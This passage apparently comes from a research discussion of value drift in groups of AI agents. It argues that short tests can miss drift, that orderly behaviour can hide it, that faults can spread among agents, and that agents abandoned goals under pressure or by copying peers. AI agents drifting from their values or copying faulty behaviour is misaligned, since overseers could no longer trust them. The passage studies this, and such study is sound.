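The lesson about short tests carries over most clearly to groups of agents, because it concerns what a test can measure and does not depend on agents resembling cells. Agents that keep their values in a short test may still drift over a longer run, or when the number or behaviour of the other agents in the group changes. The warning that orderly behaviour can hide drift also applies, provided that someone can say what the group's target is.

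It makes sense to test agents on the states that a group creates. Training them on those states could plausibly help too, since recurrent language models handle much longer texts after brief training on their own states, but those models worked alone. The lesson about copying is the weakest of the four, because a fault can spread among agents that can all read the original rule, and it can vanish when they start a new task.

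The experiments don't support the stronger claim that reaching a goal causes a system to deviate from it. Agents abandoned goals they were still pursuing, usually under pressure or after seeing others do so. In the trading simulation, agents that had completed a temporary goal typically failed by continuing to pursue it when they should have stopped.
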